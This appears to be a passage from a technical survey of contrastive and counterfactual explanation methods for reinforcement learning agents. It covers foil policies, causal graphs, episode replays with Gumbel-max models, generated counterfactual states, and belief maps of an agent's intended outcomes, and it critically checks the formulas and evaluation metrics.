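van der Waa and colleagues build this policy from the agent's own Q-values. In their grid world, the agent starts at the bottom left and has to reach the top right. Every move costs a little, and moving into forest costs slightly more. The run ends with a large penalty if the agent steps into a trap or comes next to the monster, which starts to chase it once it enters a certain area. Moves usually go in the intended direction, but not always. The agent goes up first, while the user would have it go right as far as the wall and then up.

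The foil policy chooses its actions by a combined value:

$$q_f(s,a)=q_\pi(s,a)+q_I(s,a)$$

Here $q_\pi$ is the agent's Q-value and $q_I$ is a bonus for the actions in the question. Moving right earns the bonus until the agent reaches the wall, and moving up earns it from then on. Suppose "up" has a Q-value of 8 in the first state and "right" has 6. A bonus of 3 raises "right" to 9, so the foil policy goes right. Because 3 of those 9 points come from the artificial bonus, the total is not a forecast of reward.

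The bonus fades as the simulated agent moves away from the state $s_t$ in which the user asked the question. Its weight in a later state $s_i$ is

$$w(s_i,s_t)=e^{-\left(d(s_i,s_t)/\sigma\right)^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two states. The weight is 1 at the start, 0.37 at a distance of $\sigma$ and about 0.0001 at $3\sigma$. The foil policy therefore begins with the user's plan and drifts back to the agent's own behaviour. Four parameters control it:

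| Parameter | What it sets |
|---|---|
| $\sigma$ | How far from the present state the bonus reaches |
| $n$ | The number of simulated steps, at least $3\sigma$ so that the bonus has faded by the end |
| $\epsilon$ | The margin by which the bonus lifts the user's action above the agent's own choice |
| $\gamma_f$ | The discount factor for the bonus. At 0, the foil policy takes the user's action wherever the bonus is strong enough. Near 1, it may do something else now if that allows more of the user's actions later |

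The formula that van der Waa and colleagues print for the bonus does not fit this description:

$$R_I(s_i,a_f)=\frac{\gamma_f}{\gamma}\,w(s_i,s_t)\,\big[R(s_i,a_f)-R(s_i,a_t)\big](1+\epsilon)$$

In this formula, $a_f$ is the user's action, $a_t$ is the agent's own choice and $R$ is the immediate reward. Most moves in the grid world cost the same, so the bracket is usually zero and there is no bonus. Where the user's action costs more, the bonus is negative and makes that action less likely. Setting $\gamma_f$ to 0 also removes the bonus, although their text describes this setting as the one that forces the user's action. A version that fits the text would use the gap between the Q-values, with the sign reversed:

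$$w(s_i,s_t)\,\big[q_\pi(s_i,a_t)-q_\pi(s_i,a_f)\big](1+\epsilon)$$

With $\gamma_f=0$, this expression can serve directly as $q_I$. With $\epsilon=0.5$, it gives the bonus of 3 in the example above.

Even then, the settings need care. The foil policy chooses the user's action only where $w(1+\epsilon)>1$, which for $\epsilon=0.5$ means within about $0.64\sigma$ of the start. If the wall is nine tiles away and $\sigma$ is 5, the foil policy stops following the plan after four moves and never reaches the "and then up" part. Most of the run would then follow the agent's own policy, and a user who took it as a test of the plan would be misled. Following the plan as far as the wall requires a $\sigma$ of about 15, and therefore at least 45 simulated steps.

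Van der Waa and colleagues prefer the bonus to the simpler method of forcing the agent to follow the user's instructions exactly. They prefer it because the foil policy still chooses actions in the agent's own way, and may depart from the instructions when that leads to more reward in the long run. This suits a user who has a rough idea of an alternative, but forcing the agent is better for a user who wants to know about one exact route.

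### From two runs to an answer

The method then runs both policies from the current state in a given or learned model of the environment. At each step, it takes the most probable next state, so each policy produces a single run of $n$ steps.

The raw states are coordinates, which would mean little to most users. Classifiers like those of Hayes and Shah translate them into concepts such as "in the forest". A second translation gives each action's outcome, such as reaching the goal or landing in a trap, and the designer marks every outcome as good or bad. Sentence templates turn the result into text.

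To make the answer contrastive, van der Waa and colleagues keep only the consequences that appear in the agent's run and not in the foil's. Suppose the agent's run passes through the forest and reaches the goal, while the foil's run follows the wall and ends next to the monster. The answer would be that the agent will reach the goal but has to cross the forest. Because the monster appears only in the foil's run, the answer omits it, although it is what the user most needs to hear about. Van der Waa and colleagues also describe a longer answer that lists the consequences unique to either run, which seems better for a "why not?" question.

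Both versions represent a run as a set of consequences, which doesn't record their order or how often each one occurs. If one route crosses a single forest tile and the other crosses ten, "in the forest" appears in both sets and is left out of the contrast.

### What one likely run leaves out

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) object in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* that the most likely run may cover only a small part of what could happen. Suppose each move in the grid world has a 5% chance of going wrong, and the user's route passes four tiles where a wrong move ends in a trap. The agent would fall into a trap on about 19% of attempts, which may be the only reason it takes another route. No move goes wrong in the most likely run, so the trap never appears in the explanation.

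van der Waa and colleagues mention a remedy, which is to build a Markov chain, a map of all the possible states with the probability of moving from each to the next. One can also simulate many runs and report how often each consequence occurs. Both take more computation, and the sentence templates would need to express probabilities.

Ruggeri and colleagues also object to the need for a model. A learned model makes small errors that accumulate over a run. If it predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, a run of 30 steps is entirely correct only about 55% of the time. The foil makes this worse because it leads into states that the trained agent avoids, which a model trained on the agent's experience has seen least. Ruggeri and colleagues therefore train predictors for each future step directly instead of using rollouts. Their objection is much weaker where an accurate simulator already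 exists, as it does for games and many industrial processes.

The concepts are harder to defend because a person has to write them in advance, and the answer can't include a consequence that nobody named. The designer usually has some outcomes in mind when writing the reward, so a first list is easy to write. But a user may care about something the reward ignores, such as how close the agent came to the monster without being caught.

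### Showing both outcomes

A video explanation doesn't need named concepts. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, which shows people what the agent did alongside what would have happened if it had taken a different action, the foil. COViz saves the simulator's state, forces the foil action, and lets the agent follow its own policy for a few steps (seven in the experiments). It then restores the saved state and continues the original run. In the motorway simulation, the agent's car is green, and a red rectangle moves away from it to show where the car would have been.

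By default, the foil is the agent's second-best action, which may not be the one the user had in mind. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which deals with agents programmed in terms of beliefs and goals, recommends letting users state the foil so that it matches what they expected.

COViz computes a foil run for every state in a recording, so it also has to pick out the few worth showing. It ranks them by how far apart the two runs end up after $k$ steps:

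$$I_k(s)=\left|\,v_\pi\big(s_k^{\text{fact}}\big)-v_\pi\big(s_k^{\text{foil}}\big)\right|$$

This measure of importance compares only the final states. Amitai and colleagues trained one agent with a reward of 8 for every lane change. If its car changes lanes and comes back while the foil car stays in its lane, the two may end in the same position. The importance is then zero, even though the agent's car earned 16 points more. The full difference in value would also include the rewards collected along the way.

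They also tried ranking states by the gap between Q-values, which exposed a limit of one-step foils. In states with large gaps, the agent had such a strong reason to return to its original path that it undid the foil action immediately. The videos of the two runs therefore looked almost the same, even though the choice mattered according to the Q-values. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead, which is close to what the fading bonus does.

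### Causal graphs

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, replace the simulator with a causal graph. Each node is a quantity in the environment, and each arrow is labelled with the action through which one quantity affects another. In a simplified StarCraft II with four actions, building a supply depot raises the number of depots. That number affects how many units the agent has, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys, and destroying them brings the reward. A person draws the arrows, and regression models estimate the size of each effect from the agent's experience during training.

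To answer "why build a depot?", the method follows the arrows from the action to the reward and keeps the first and last links. To answer "why not build barracks?", it estimates what the variables would have to be for barracks to be the right choice, and reports the values that differ from the current ones. In the paper's example, the agent has one depot, and barracks would be the right choice if it had three. The method answers that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

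From this explanation, the user learns what the agent is short of, but not what would have happened if the agent had built barracks, which a rollout would show. The stated goal also does little to explain the choice, because barracks serve the same goal.

Saulières says the method's shortcoming is its hand-drawn causal graph, and lists other work in which a program learns such a graph from interaction. Madumal and colleagues argue that saying which variables affect which is much easier than learning a full model of the environment, and that data can be used to check the graph's arrows. Their argument is plausible for nine variables in a game with published rules, but less so for a robot that sees through a camera.

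A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the regression models describe the environment and not the policy, so they explain why an action would be a good idea, whether or not that is why the agent chose it. The follow-up adds a small decision tree fitted to the agent's choices. For a "why not?" question, it finds the tests in the tree that led to the agent's action, shifts their thresholds slightly to reach the foil, and keeps the variables that also lie on the foil's causal chain.

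The tree correctly predicted the agent's next action in 97% of cases in StarCraft II, but only 73% in Lunar Lander and 68% for a simulated two-legged walker. It was more accurate than the regression models in every test, but about a third of its explanations for the walker would still give reasons for an action other than the one the agent took.

The same work adds the "distal" action, a later action that the present one makes possible. The idea came from 240 explanations of agents' behaviour written by 30 people. Future actions were one of the most common elements in these explanations. The idea follows a pattern that psychologists call an opportunity chain, where one event enables a second, which causes a third. For example, a storm leaves water on the road, which allows ice to form, and the ice causes someone to slip the next day.

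A recurrent neural network, which reads sequences, learns to predict the distal action from the agent's recent states and actions. If the user asks why the agent trains a marine instead of building barracks, the answer now adds that more marines will enable an attack. This is closer to how people explain plans, and it gives the user some information about the future without a simulation. It doesn't include how soon the attack will come or what the foil would have enabled.

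### Asking for a different order

A user may care only about the order of events and have no particular moves in mind. For teams of agents, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, check whether the trained policy can ever produce the order the user asks about.

In their example, robots II and III put out a fire, I and II remove an obstacle, and I and III rescue a victim. The user asks why I and II don't remove the obstacle first, after which I rescues the victim alone and II and III fight the fire. If $\tau_1$, $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$ stand for these three events, the question becomes a logical formula:

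$$P_{>0}\big[\Diamond(\tau_1\wedge\Diamond(\tau_2\wedge\Diamond\tau_3))\big]$$

The diamond means "eventually", and $P_{>0}$ means "with a probability above zero". The system works through the question in four steps:

1. It records runs of the policy and reduces each state to a list of which robot has completed which task. The result is a small map of the team's behaviour, with probabilities taken from the recorded runs.
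2. A model checker, a program that searches such a map exhaustively, looks for a path that satisfies the formula.
3. If there is none, the system runs more simulations, starting from the states that agree best with the requested order, and checks again.
4. If it still finds no path, it takes the first task that fails and looks for the shortest logical condition that separates the states where the team has completed this task from the rest. It turns the condition into a sentence, corrects the request and repeats the check.

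In the example, the method finds two problems with the user's plan. The robots must put out the fire before they remove the obstacle, and robot I needs robot III's help with the victim. Once both problems are corrected, the requested order is possible.

A single fitting path is enough to call the user's order "possible", however improbable that path is. An answer of "impossible" can be wrong because the simulations may miss such a path. Boggess and colleagues used ten extra simulations per question, and ten ordinary runs would have about a 60% chance of missing an order that occurs in 5% of runs. Starting from promising states lowers that chance, but the researchers claim only that an answer of "impossible" holds with high probability, given enough simulation.

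The reasons also come entirely from runs of the trained policy. If the robots could remove the obstacle first but had learned always to fight the fire first, the system's explanation would still be that the fire "must" come first. Running a foil policy that goes to the obstacle first would show whether the robots can do so, and what the team loses by the change, which the formula leaves out.

In tests with up to nine agents, confirming a possible order took 0.8 to 24 seconds, and explaining an impossible one took 2 to 127 seconds.

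### Letting a language model build the foil

All these methods need the question in a form a program can process. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate questions from everyday language. The model plays five roles. A coordinator chooses the right tool, a coder writes any program needed, an evaluator checks whether the program does what the user asked, a debugger works out what went wrong, and an explainer puts the results into words.

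They tested it on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at target levels. Users can describe a foil in three ways. They can name an action, such as holding the first pump at 2.5 volts for a certain time, or ask for different behaviour, such as "more conservative". They can also name a different controller, such as one that only switches the pumps between two settings, and the coder then writes that controller as a program.

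For "more conservative", the language model picks a smoothing factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and each new voltage moves only part of the way to the agent's original one:

$$a_t^{\text{new}}=a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}+\alpha\,\big(a_t-a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}\big)$$

If the agent raises the voltage from 2 to 6 and keeps it there, a factor of 0.3 gives voltages of 3.2, 4.0 and 4.6 over the next three steps. A factor above 1 makes the behaviour more aggressive. The system runs the foil in a simulator and compares the water levels and rewards with those of the original run.

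In one example, the agent's actions at first moved the level in one tank the wrong way after the target changed. A user could reasonably take this for a mistake and ask what would happen if the agent did the opposite. The simulation showed that the opposite behaviour would fix the problem in that tank but worsen it in the other, and would control the levels less well overall.

On 90 test questions, GPT-4.1 chose the right tool about 97% of the time. Writing new controllers was harder. The system often repeated the same error until it ran out of attempts, but adding the debugger greatly reduced these failures.

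These figures measure whether the system picks a suitable tool and produces a program that the evaluator accepts. The evaluator is a language model, so it may misread the question in the same way as the coder. For example, an engineer who asks for "conservative" control might mean keeping the tanks well below the brim. A program that smooths the voltage instead would answer a different question, and no error message would appear. Users can catch this mistake only if they see the foil's actions along with the explanation.

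*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) lets the language model choose the foils as well. Given a question such as why a car changed lanes, the model can query a driving simulator for up to ten rounds to test the effect of changing a car's actions or removing another car. In one case, the car stayed in its lane when the car beside it was removed or prevented from merging, so the model identified the merging car as the cause. The cars in these tests followed planning algorithms, but the method needs only a policy and a simulator in which it can override the policy's actions.

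Another language model compared the explanations with ones written by experts and scored them for correctness from 1 to 5. Access to the simulator raised the average score for all five models tested, for example from 3.59 to 4.23 for o4-mini. However, the comparison favours the simulator, because Gyevnár and colleagues used the explanation from the highest-scoring round, while models without the simulator had only one attempt. Explanations from two of the models helped the evaluator predict the car's next action, but those from the other three made its predictions worse.

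In all of this work, someone has to supply the alternative behaviour. Kim and colleagues would like to let users name a result instead and have the system find the behaviour that leads to it. *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* (2023) does this for one kind of result, by searching for the smallest change that gives a policy a specified average return. A user could ask what the agent would have to do differently to score 20% more, but not how it could reach the goal without crossing the forest.

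## Replaying an episode or changing the situation

Simulating the user's plan shows what could happen if the agent tried it from the same state. People who ask about a past episode often want to know what would have happened in that particular episode. For instance, after a patient dies, the family may ask whether this patient would have lived on another drug, with everything else about the case unchanged.

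One kind of counterfactual explanation replays the episode with one or more different actions. The other kind changes the situation until the agent acts differently, for example by moving the drone's treasure chest nearer.

### The same luck

Suppose an agent calls heads or tails before someone tosses a fair coin, and earns 1 point for a correct call. Both calls have a Q-value of 0.5. In one episode, the agent calls heads and the coin lands tails. Replaying the episode with the same toss but a call of tails gives 1 point. The Q-value of tails is still 0.5, because it averages over both possible outcomes of the toss.

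The Q-values are useful for judging the policy, and they show that calling heads was as good as calling tails. Someone who wants to know why the episode went badly can learn from the replay that tails would have won this time. An ordinary rollout doesn't show this, because it tosses the coin again.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, call the forward-looking probabilities "interventional" and the retrospective ones "counterfactual". They also prove that replaying every episode under a new policy and averaging the counterfactual rewards gives that policy's ordinary, interventional expected reward. In the coin game, the opposite call turns every loss into a win and every win into a loss, so the average stays at 0.5. Replays show which episodes an expected gain would come from.

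### Inferring the luck from what happened

To replay an episode, one needs a structural causal model. In such a model, the next state follows with certainty from the state, the action and a noise variable $u_t$ that contains all the chance:

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,u_t)$$

One first works out which noise values fit what happened, then changes the action and computes the next state with the same noise.

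The difficulty is that many functions $f$ fit the same probabilities. For example, a machine could run the coin game with either of two programs. The first draws the face of the coin and compares it with the call. The second draws "win" or "lose" and then displays a matching face. Both programs give every call an even chance of winning and show each face half the time, so no one could use records of past games to tell which program was running. But if a player called heads and lost, calling tails would have won under the first program and lost under the second.

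Replaying an episode requires an assumption about what would have happened under another action with the same luck, and data cannot test that assumption. Even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities, on which Q-values depend, is not enough to show whether it is correct.

Oberst and Sontag propose a particular form for $f$, the Gumbel-max model:

$$s_{t+1}=\arg\max_j\big[\log P(j\mid s_t,a_t)+g_j\big]$$

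Each possible next state $j$ gets a random bonus $g_j$ from the Gumbel distribution, which is added to the log of the state's transition probability. The state with the highest sum occurs. This procedure can reproduce any set of transition probabilities. To replay a step, one can draw many sets of bonuses, keep those that lead to the observed state, and then use the same bonuses with the other action's probabilities to find which state would have occurred.

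An example from their paper shows how much the choice of model matters. One action leads to outcomes A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and B occurs. Another action would have given them probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A simple alternative to the Gumbel-max model lays the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the outcome where a random number falls. The result of the replay then depends on the order of the outcomes along the line.

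| Result of the other action | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Replay, order A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Replay, order A, B, D, C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Replay, Gumbel-max | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 |

The second row is odd. The other action makes C less likely and leaves B as likely as before, yet the replay moves from B to C. Oberst and Sontag rule this out with a condition they call counterfactual stability. If $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities under the original and the other action, an outcome $j$ can replace the observed outcome $i$ only if

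$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j}>\frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

They proved that the Gumbel-max model always meets this condition. The condition is sensible, but the result of a replay still depends on how the designer describes the states. If the states of the coin game are "won" and "lost", the other call doesn't change their probabilities, so in the Gumbel-max replay the agent loses again. If the states are the faces of the coin, the agent wins. If each state records both the call and the face, the two calls lead to entirely different states, and the agent has an even chance of winning.

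The problem is much smaller for an agent in a simulator because, unlike with a patient, a program determines how chance works and researchers can store the random numbers it used.

### Replaying medical records

Oberst and Sontag tried the method on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They generated 1,000 patient records with a good treatment policy, then trained a second policy on these records with the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status hidden. The second policy was worse, as they intended, but it scored higher than the first on two standard estimates of performance from the records and on the average over replays.

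The individual replays were more useful. In about 10% of the records, the patient had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the second policy. A doctor can check such cases against the patients' charts. In one of them, the second policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model did not include glucose, so it predicted a quick discharge. The replay was wrong about this patient, but it helped reveal a flaw in the policy that was not visible in the averages.

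Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, search for the best alternative that differs from the recorded actions in at most $k$ places. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the highest expected reward over the last $r$ steps, starting from state $s$, with at most $c$ changes still available. If $\hat a$ is the recorded action at that point, then

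$$h(s,r,c)=\max\Big\{R(s,\hat a)+\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,\hat a)\,h(s',r-1,c),\;\max_{a\neq\hat a}\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Big]\Big\}$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, and $\tilde P$ is the probability of each next state in a Gumbel-max replay of that step. The first option keeps the recorded action, and the second replaces it and uses up one change. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. Because the record does not fully determine the noise, the result is a policy whose changes may depend on how the replay unfolds.

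Tsirtsis and colleagues applied their method to data from 73 people with depression who had received up to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy in a clinical trial. The state was the severity of the symptoms on a five-level scale, and the action was the session's theme, chosen from 11. Changing up to three themes improved the expected outcome by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients. They take this to mean that most therapists had chosen almost optimally.

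The data may also be too sparse to show what would have helped, because the 55 combinations of severity and theme can each have occurred at most about 25 times on average. Therapists know more about a patient than a severity score. If they chose a theme mainly for patients who were about to improve anyway, the theme would look more effective than it was.

For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. Around the time the patient's symptoms began to worsen, the replays often replaced cognitive restructuring, which works on a patient's thoughts, with behavioural activation, which works on what the patient does. A psychologist from the trial found this sensible because restructuring is very hard for someone with severe symptoms. Her view supports the advice in general, but it can't confirm that this patient would have done better.

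### Bounds instead of a single answer

Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations depend crucially on the causal model they chose. A more cautious approach is to compute the range of answers over all the causal models that fit the data. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) does this when the transition probabilities are known. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, extend the method to probabilities estimated from limited data. They then look for the smallest number of action changes that would have achieved a required expected reward even in the worst case.

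Without further assumptions, the range is often 0 to 1, as it is for the coin. Lally and colleagues therefore assume counterfactual stability, along with a second condition under which seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the replay. If the states of the coin game are "won" and "lost", these conditions narrow the range to a single answer, that the agent would have lost again, which is wrong for an ordinary coin. The bounds no longer depend on Gumbel noise, but they still depend on the two conditions and on how the designer describes the states.

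### Doses instead of choices

Counting changed actions doesn't work well when an action is a quantity, because a tiny change in a dose would count as much as a large one. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between the recorded actions $a_i$ and the alternative actions $a'_i$ instead:

$$D=\sum_i\frac{|a_i-a'_i|}{|a_i|+\delta}$$

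The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. Distance is relative to the original value, so raising a dose from 0.1 to 0.2 units is a distance of about 1, while raising it from 1.0 to 1.1 is a distance of about 0.1.

A new policy learns to maximize its reward minus a penalty proportional to $D$, which is applied at the end of each episode. In one example, an agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient every three minutes for an hour and earns a reward of 12.8 for keeping the patient's blood glucose in range. A nearby sequence of doses, at a distance of 1.13, earns 13.7. The designer can also fix the dose in certain states, such as 0.03 units whenever glucose falls below 100 mg/dL, so that the alternative follows a doctor's rules.

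This method needs no causal model, but although the new policy starts from the same state, the random events that follow are sampled again. In a highly random environment, an alternative may therefore score higher by chance.

According to AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), the method found better alternatives in over 50 to 80% of test cases. A case counts as a success if at least one of several attempts beats the original score. If each rerun of the original policy had an even chance of beating its first score, at least one of five reruns would do so about 97% of the time, without any better plan. Dong and colleagues also compare their method with reruns of the original policy, which is more informative than the success rate alone.

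### Changing what the agent sees

In the second sense of "counterfactual", the situation is changed. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) describes a Pac-Man agent that doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. The agent may be avoiding a ghost, or it may have failed to recognise the path. If it takes the path in an otherwise identical picture without the ghost, the ghost was probably the reason.

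Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, define a counterfactual state as one that differs minimally from the original but makes the agent choose a given other action. For Atari games, they generate these states as pictures:

1. An encoder compresses the original picture into 16 numbers. Its training removes any information from which another network could predict the agent's action.
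2. A generator learns to redraw the picture from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Since the 16 numbers hardly reflect the action, the generator has to rely on the probabilities for whatever in the picture goes with it.
3. The search starts from the agent's internal representation of the picture, in a compressed form $z_0$. It looks for a nearby point $z$ at which the agent is likely to choose the other action $a'$, by minimising

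$$\lVert z-z_0\rVert^2+\log\big(1-\pi(a'\mid z)\big)$$

4. The generator draws a new picture from the original 16 numbers and the action probabilities at $z$.

Olson and colleagues also trained a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. The counterfactual states generated for this agent changed other things but never moved the ship, which was evidence that the agent could not see it. The generator also drew some impossible pictures. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, it once drew two submarines, although none of its training pictures had more than one.

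Using real pictures avoids this problem, but the closest match can differ so much from the original that it gives little indication of why the agent acted differently. Olson and colleagues searched 25 million recorded frames for those in which the agent acted differently, and picked the one whose internal representation in the agent was most similar to the original's. Sometimes many enemies had appeared or vanished in that frame, or the game had restarted.

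Huber and colleagues generate altered frames in a simpler way. They sort recorded frames by the action the agent chose, then train a network to convert a frame from one group into a frame from another, as similar networks convert pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. A second network checks whether the new frame looks real and belongs to the right group. The first network must also convert the new frame back into the original, which discourages needless changes.

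### Why closeness in pixels misleads

A natural measure of "minimal change" is the average difference between the pixels of the two pictures. Huber and colleagues report it as a proximity score, where 1 means the pictures are identical. Their method scored between 0.995 and 0.998 across five agents, and the older method of Olson and colleagues scored between 0.992 and 0.995, so both are nearly perfect by this measure.

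However, the older method's pictures made the agent choose the intended action only 17 to 28% of the time, compared with 46 to 70% for the newer method. A high score is easy to get because most of an Atari picture is background. An unchanged picture would score 1 and explain nothing, while deleting a bullet that is about to hit the player would barely lower the score. Olson and colleagues had to adjust their training because it otherwise favored perfecting the background over drawing the bullets.

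Requiring that the action change doesn't solve the problem either, because neural networks often react to changes in pixels that a person can't see. A picture with such a change is extremely close to the original and changes the action, but a person looking at it would learn nothing.

Even the success rates have a weakness, because they are measured on frozen scenes that the agent would seldom meet in play. These agents take the last four frames as input, which lets them detect movement, but the newer method generates only one. Huber and colleagues therefore test it by showing the agent four copies of that frame.

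### States the agent could get to

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, object that two states can have nearly the same features and still be far apart in the task. Their example is a chess position in which a certain move would be best. It looks very similar to the position on the board, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other. They propose additional criteria for sequential tasks:

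- **Reachability:** how many steps it takes to get from the original state to the changed one, if the rules allow it at all.
- **Cost:** how hard each change is to make. Changing an agent's goal, for example, may be harder than changing one feature of its surroundings.
- **Certainty:** how reliably the steps lead to the changed state when chance plays a part.

These criteria matter most when the explanation is meant as advice. A StarCraft player who asks why the agent didn't attack can use the answer that it would first have to build an army. A developer who only wants to know whether a ghost affected the agent's action can find out from an image that could never occur in the game, as long as the agent reacts to that image as it would to a real one.

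Gajcin and Dusparic also argue that it is worth changing things other than features, such as the agent's goal. A passenger may wonder why a driverless taxi is taking a detour. A useful answer may be that the taxi is going to pick up someone else, and would have taken the direct route if its goal had been to deliver the current passenger first.

*RACCER* (2023) uses some of these criteria to guide a search. Starting from the current state, it tries sequences of actions in the agent's environment until it finds a state in which the agent would choose the other action. It favors short sequences that the agent's policy is likely to produce and that reliably lead to that state. In two small grid tasks, the states it found were easier to reach and gave the desired outcome more often than those from earlier methods.

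### A comparison on shared bicycles

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared the two approaches on a simulated bicycle-sharing scheme. The agent moves up to ten bicycles at a time between five stations to prevent shortages, and each state has 38 features. They tested *RACCER* with its original tree search and in two faster versions. "Advance" searches for future actions that would lead to a different decision, and "Rewind" searches for past actions that would have led to one. They chose 100 states with a large gap between the best and worst actions.

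| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER, tree search | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training beforehand | About 16 hours | None | None | None |
| Time per explanation | Under 1 millisecond | 191 seconds | 35 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Share of features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Proximity score (higher is closer) | 0.567 | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.560 |
| Possible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

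All four methods found an explanation for 99% of the states. The proximity scores are again a poor guide, because the tree search got the lowest score even though it changed less than half as many features as GANterfactual-RL. Nearly a fifth of the states from GANterfactual-RL broke a basic rule, such as having more bicycles at a station than it could hold. The *RACCER* versions could hardly break such rules, because they only visit states that the simulator produces.

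An operator who needs an answer immediately would have to accept the long training and filter out the impossible states. *RACCER* looks like the better choice for an operator who has a simulator and can wait a minute or more. But the comparison didn't measure how easily or reliably one could reach the changed states, which *RACCER* was designed to improve.

The test was also easier than answering a user's question, because Gajcin and colleagues accepted any change of action, and an action is one of about 250 combinations of source, destination and number of bicycles. A state in which the agent moves nine bicycles instead of ten would count as a success, but it wouldn't help an operator who wanted to know why the agent hadn't sent the bicycles to a different station.

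## Which future states the agent expects

A rollout shows what happens when a policy runs in an environment, but the agent may have learned something false about where its actions lead. A person may therefore want to know which future states the agent's value estimate was based on. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) call these states the agent's intended outcome. They proved that no general method can recover it from a trained agent's values, and proposed recording it during training.

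### Two routes with the same value

The proof uses a small decision tree in which two different routes from the starting state have the same value. Suppose every run begins with the same step, which earns nothing and leads to a fork, where turning left or right earns 1 point and ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.95, both turns have a Q-value of 1, and the first step has a Q-value of 0.95. These Q-values are the same for an agent that always turns left, one that always turns right, and one that tosses a coin. A procedure that uses only the Q-values must give the same answer for all three agents, so it is wrong about at least two.

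The problem can arise without a tie between actions. Suppose the agent can only pull a lever, which opens one of two doors, and the rooms behind them are equally valuable. The Q-value of pulling the lever is the same whichever door opens. Someone who knows what the agent would do in every state still has to know how the environment responds to predict which room the agent can enter.

In the NeurIPS reviews published with the paper, one reviewer correctly objected that a single counterexample shows that such explanations are sometimes impossible, not that they always are. If no two routes tie and the user has a map of the environment, the user can trace the agent's route from the Q-values. The theorem rules out a method that works for every agent from its values alone.

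Someone with the policy and a simulator can still start many runs at the fork and count how many turn left. The same reviewer asked what the new method offered beyond this, since simulating an agent is usually easy.

It is even possible to look for evidence of intention after the fact. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, do so with a policy and a model of the environment. For an event such as a collision, they calculate its probability under the agent's policy, $P_\pi$, and the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could produce. They then compute

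$$\rho=\frac{P_\pi-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}$$

If the policies' chances of hitting a pedestrian range from 10% to 90% and the car's own policy has an 82% chance, then $\rho$ is 0.9. Cano Córdoba and colleagues count this as evidence of intention only if that range is wide, because otherwise the car had little influence on the result. The measure can't separate aims from side effects, though. A taxi that has to cross a bridge to reach its passenger would score 1 for crossing it.

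### A map that learns with the Q-values

Yau and colleagues keep a second table, the belief map, beside the table of Q-values. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it lists how often the agent expects to take each action $u$ in each state $x$ from then on, with later visits discounted:

$$H(s,a)[x,u]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_n\gamma^n\,\mathbf 1\{s_n=x,\,a_n=u\}\;\Big|\;s,\,a,\text{ then }\pi\Big]$$

The term $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the agent takes $u$ in $x$ at step $n$ and 0 otherwise. The Q-value is the sum of all entries, each multiplied by the reward for its state and action.

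The agent learns both tables from the same experience. Suppose it takes $a$ in $s$, receives the reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, where $a^+$ is the action with the highest Q-value. With a step size $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the updates are

$$q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[r+\gamma\,q(s',a^+)\big]$$

$$H(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,H(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[\mathbf 1_{s,a}+\gamma\,H(s',a^+)\big]$$

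where $\mathbf 1_{s,a}$ is a map with a 1 for the present state and action and zeros everywhere else. The second rule is the first with a visit in place of the reward.

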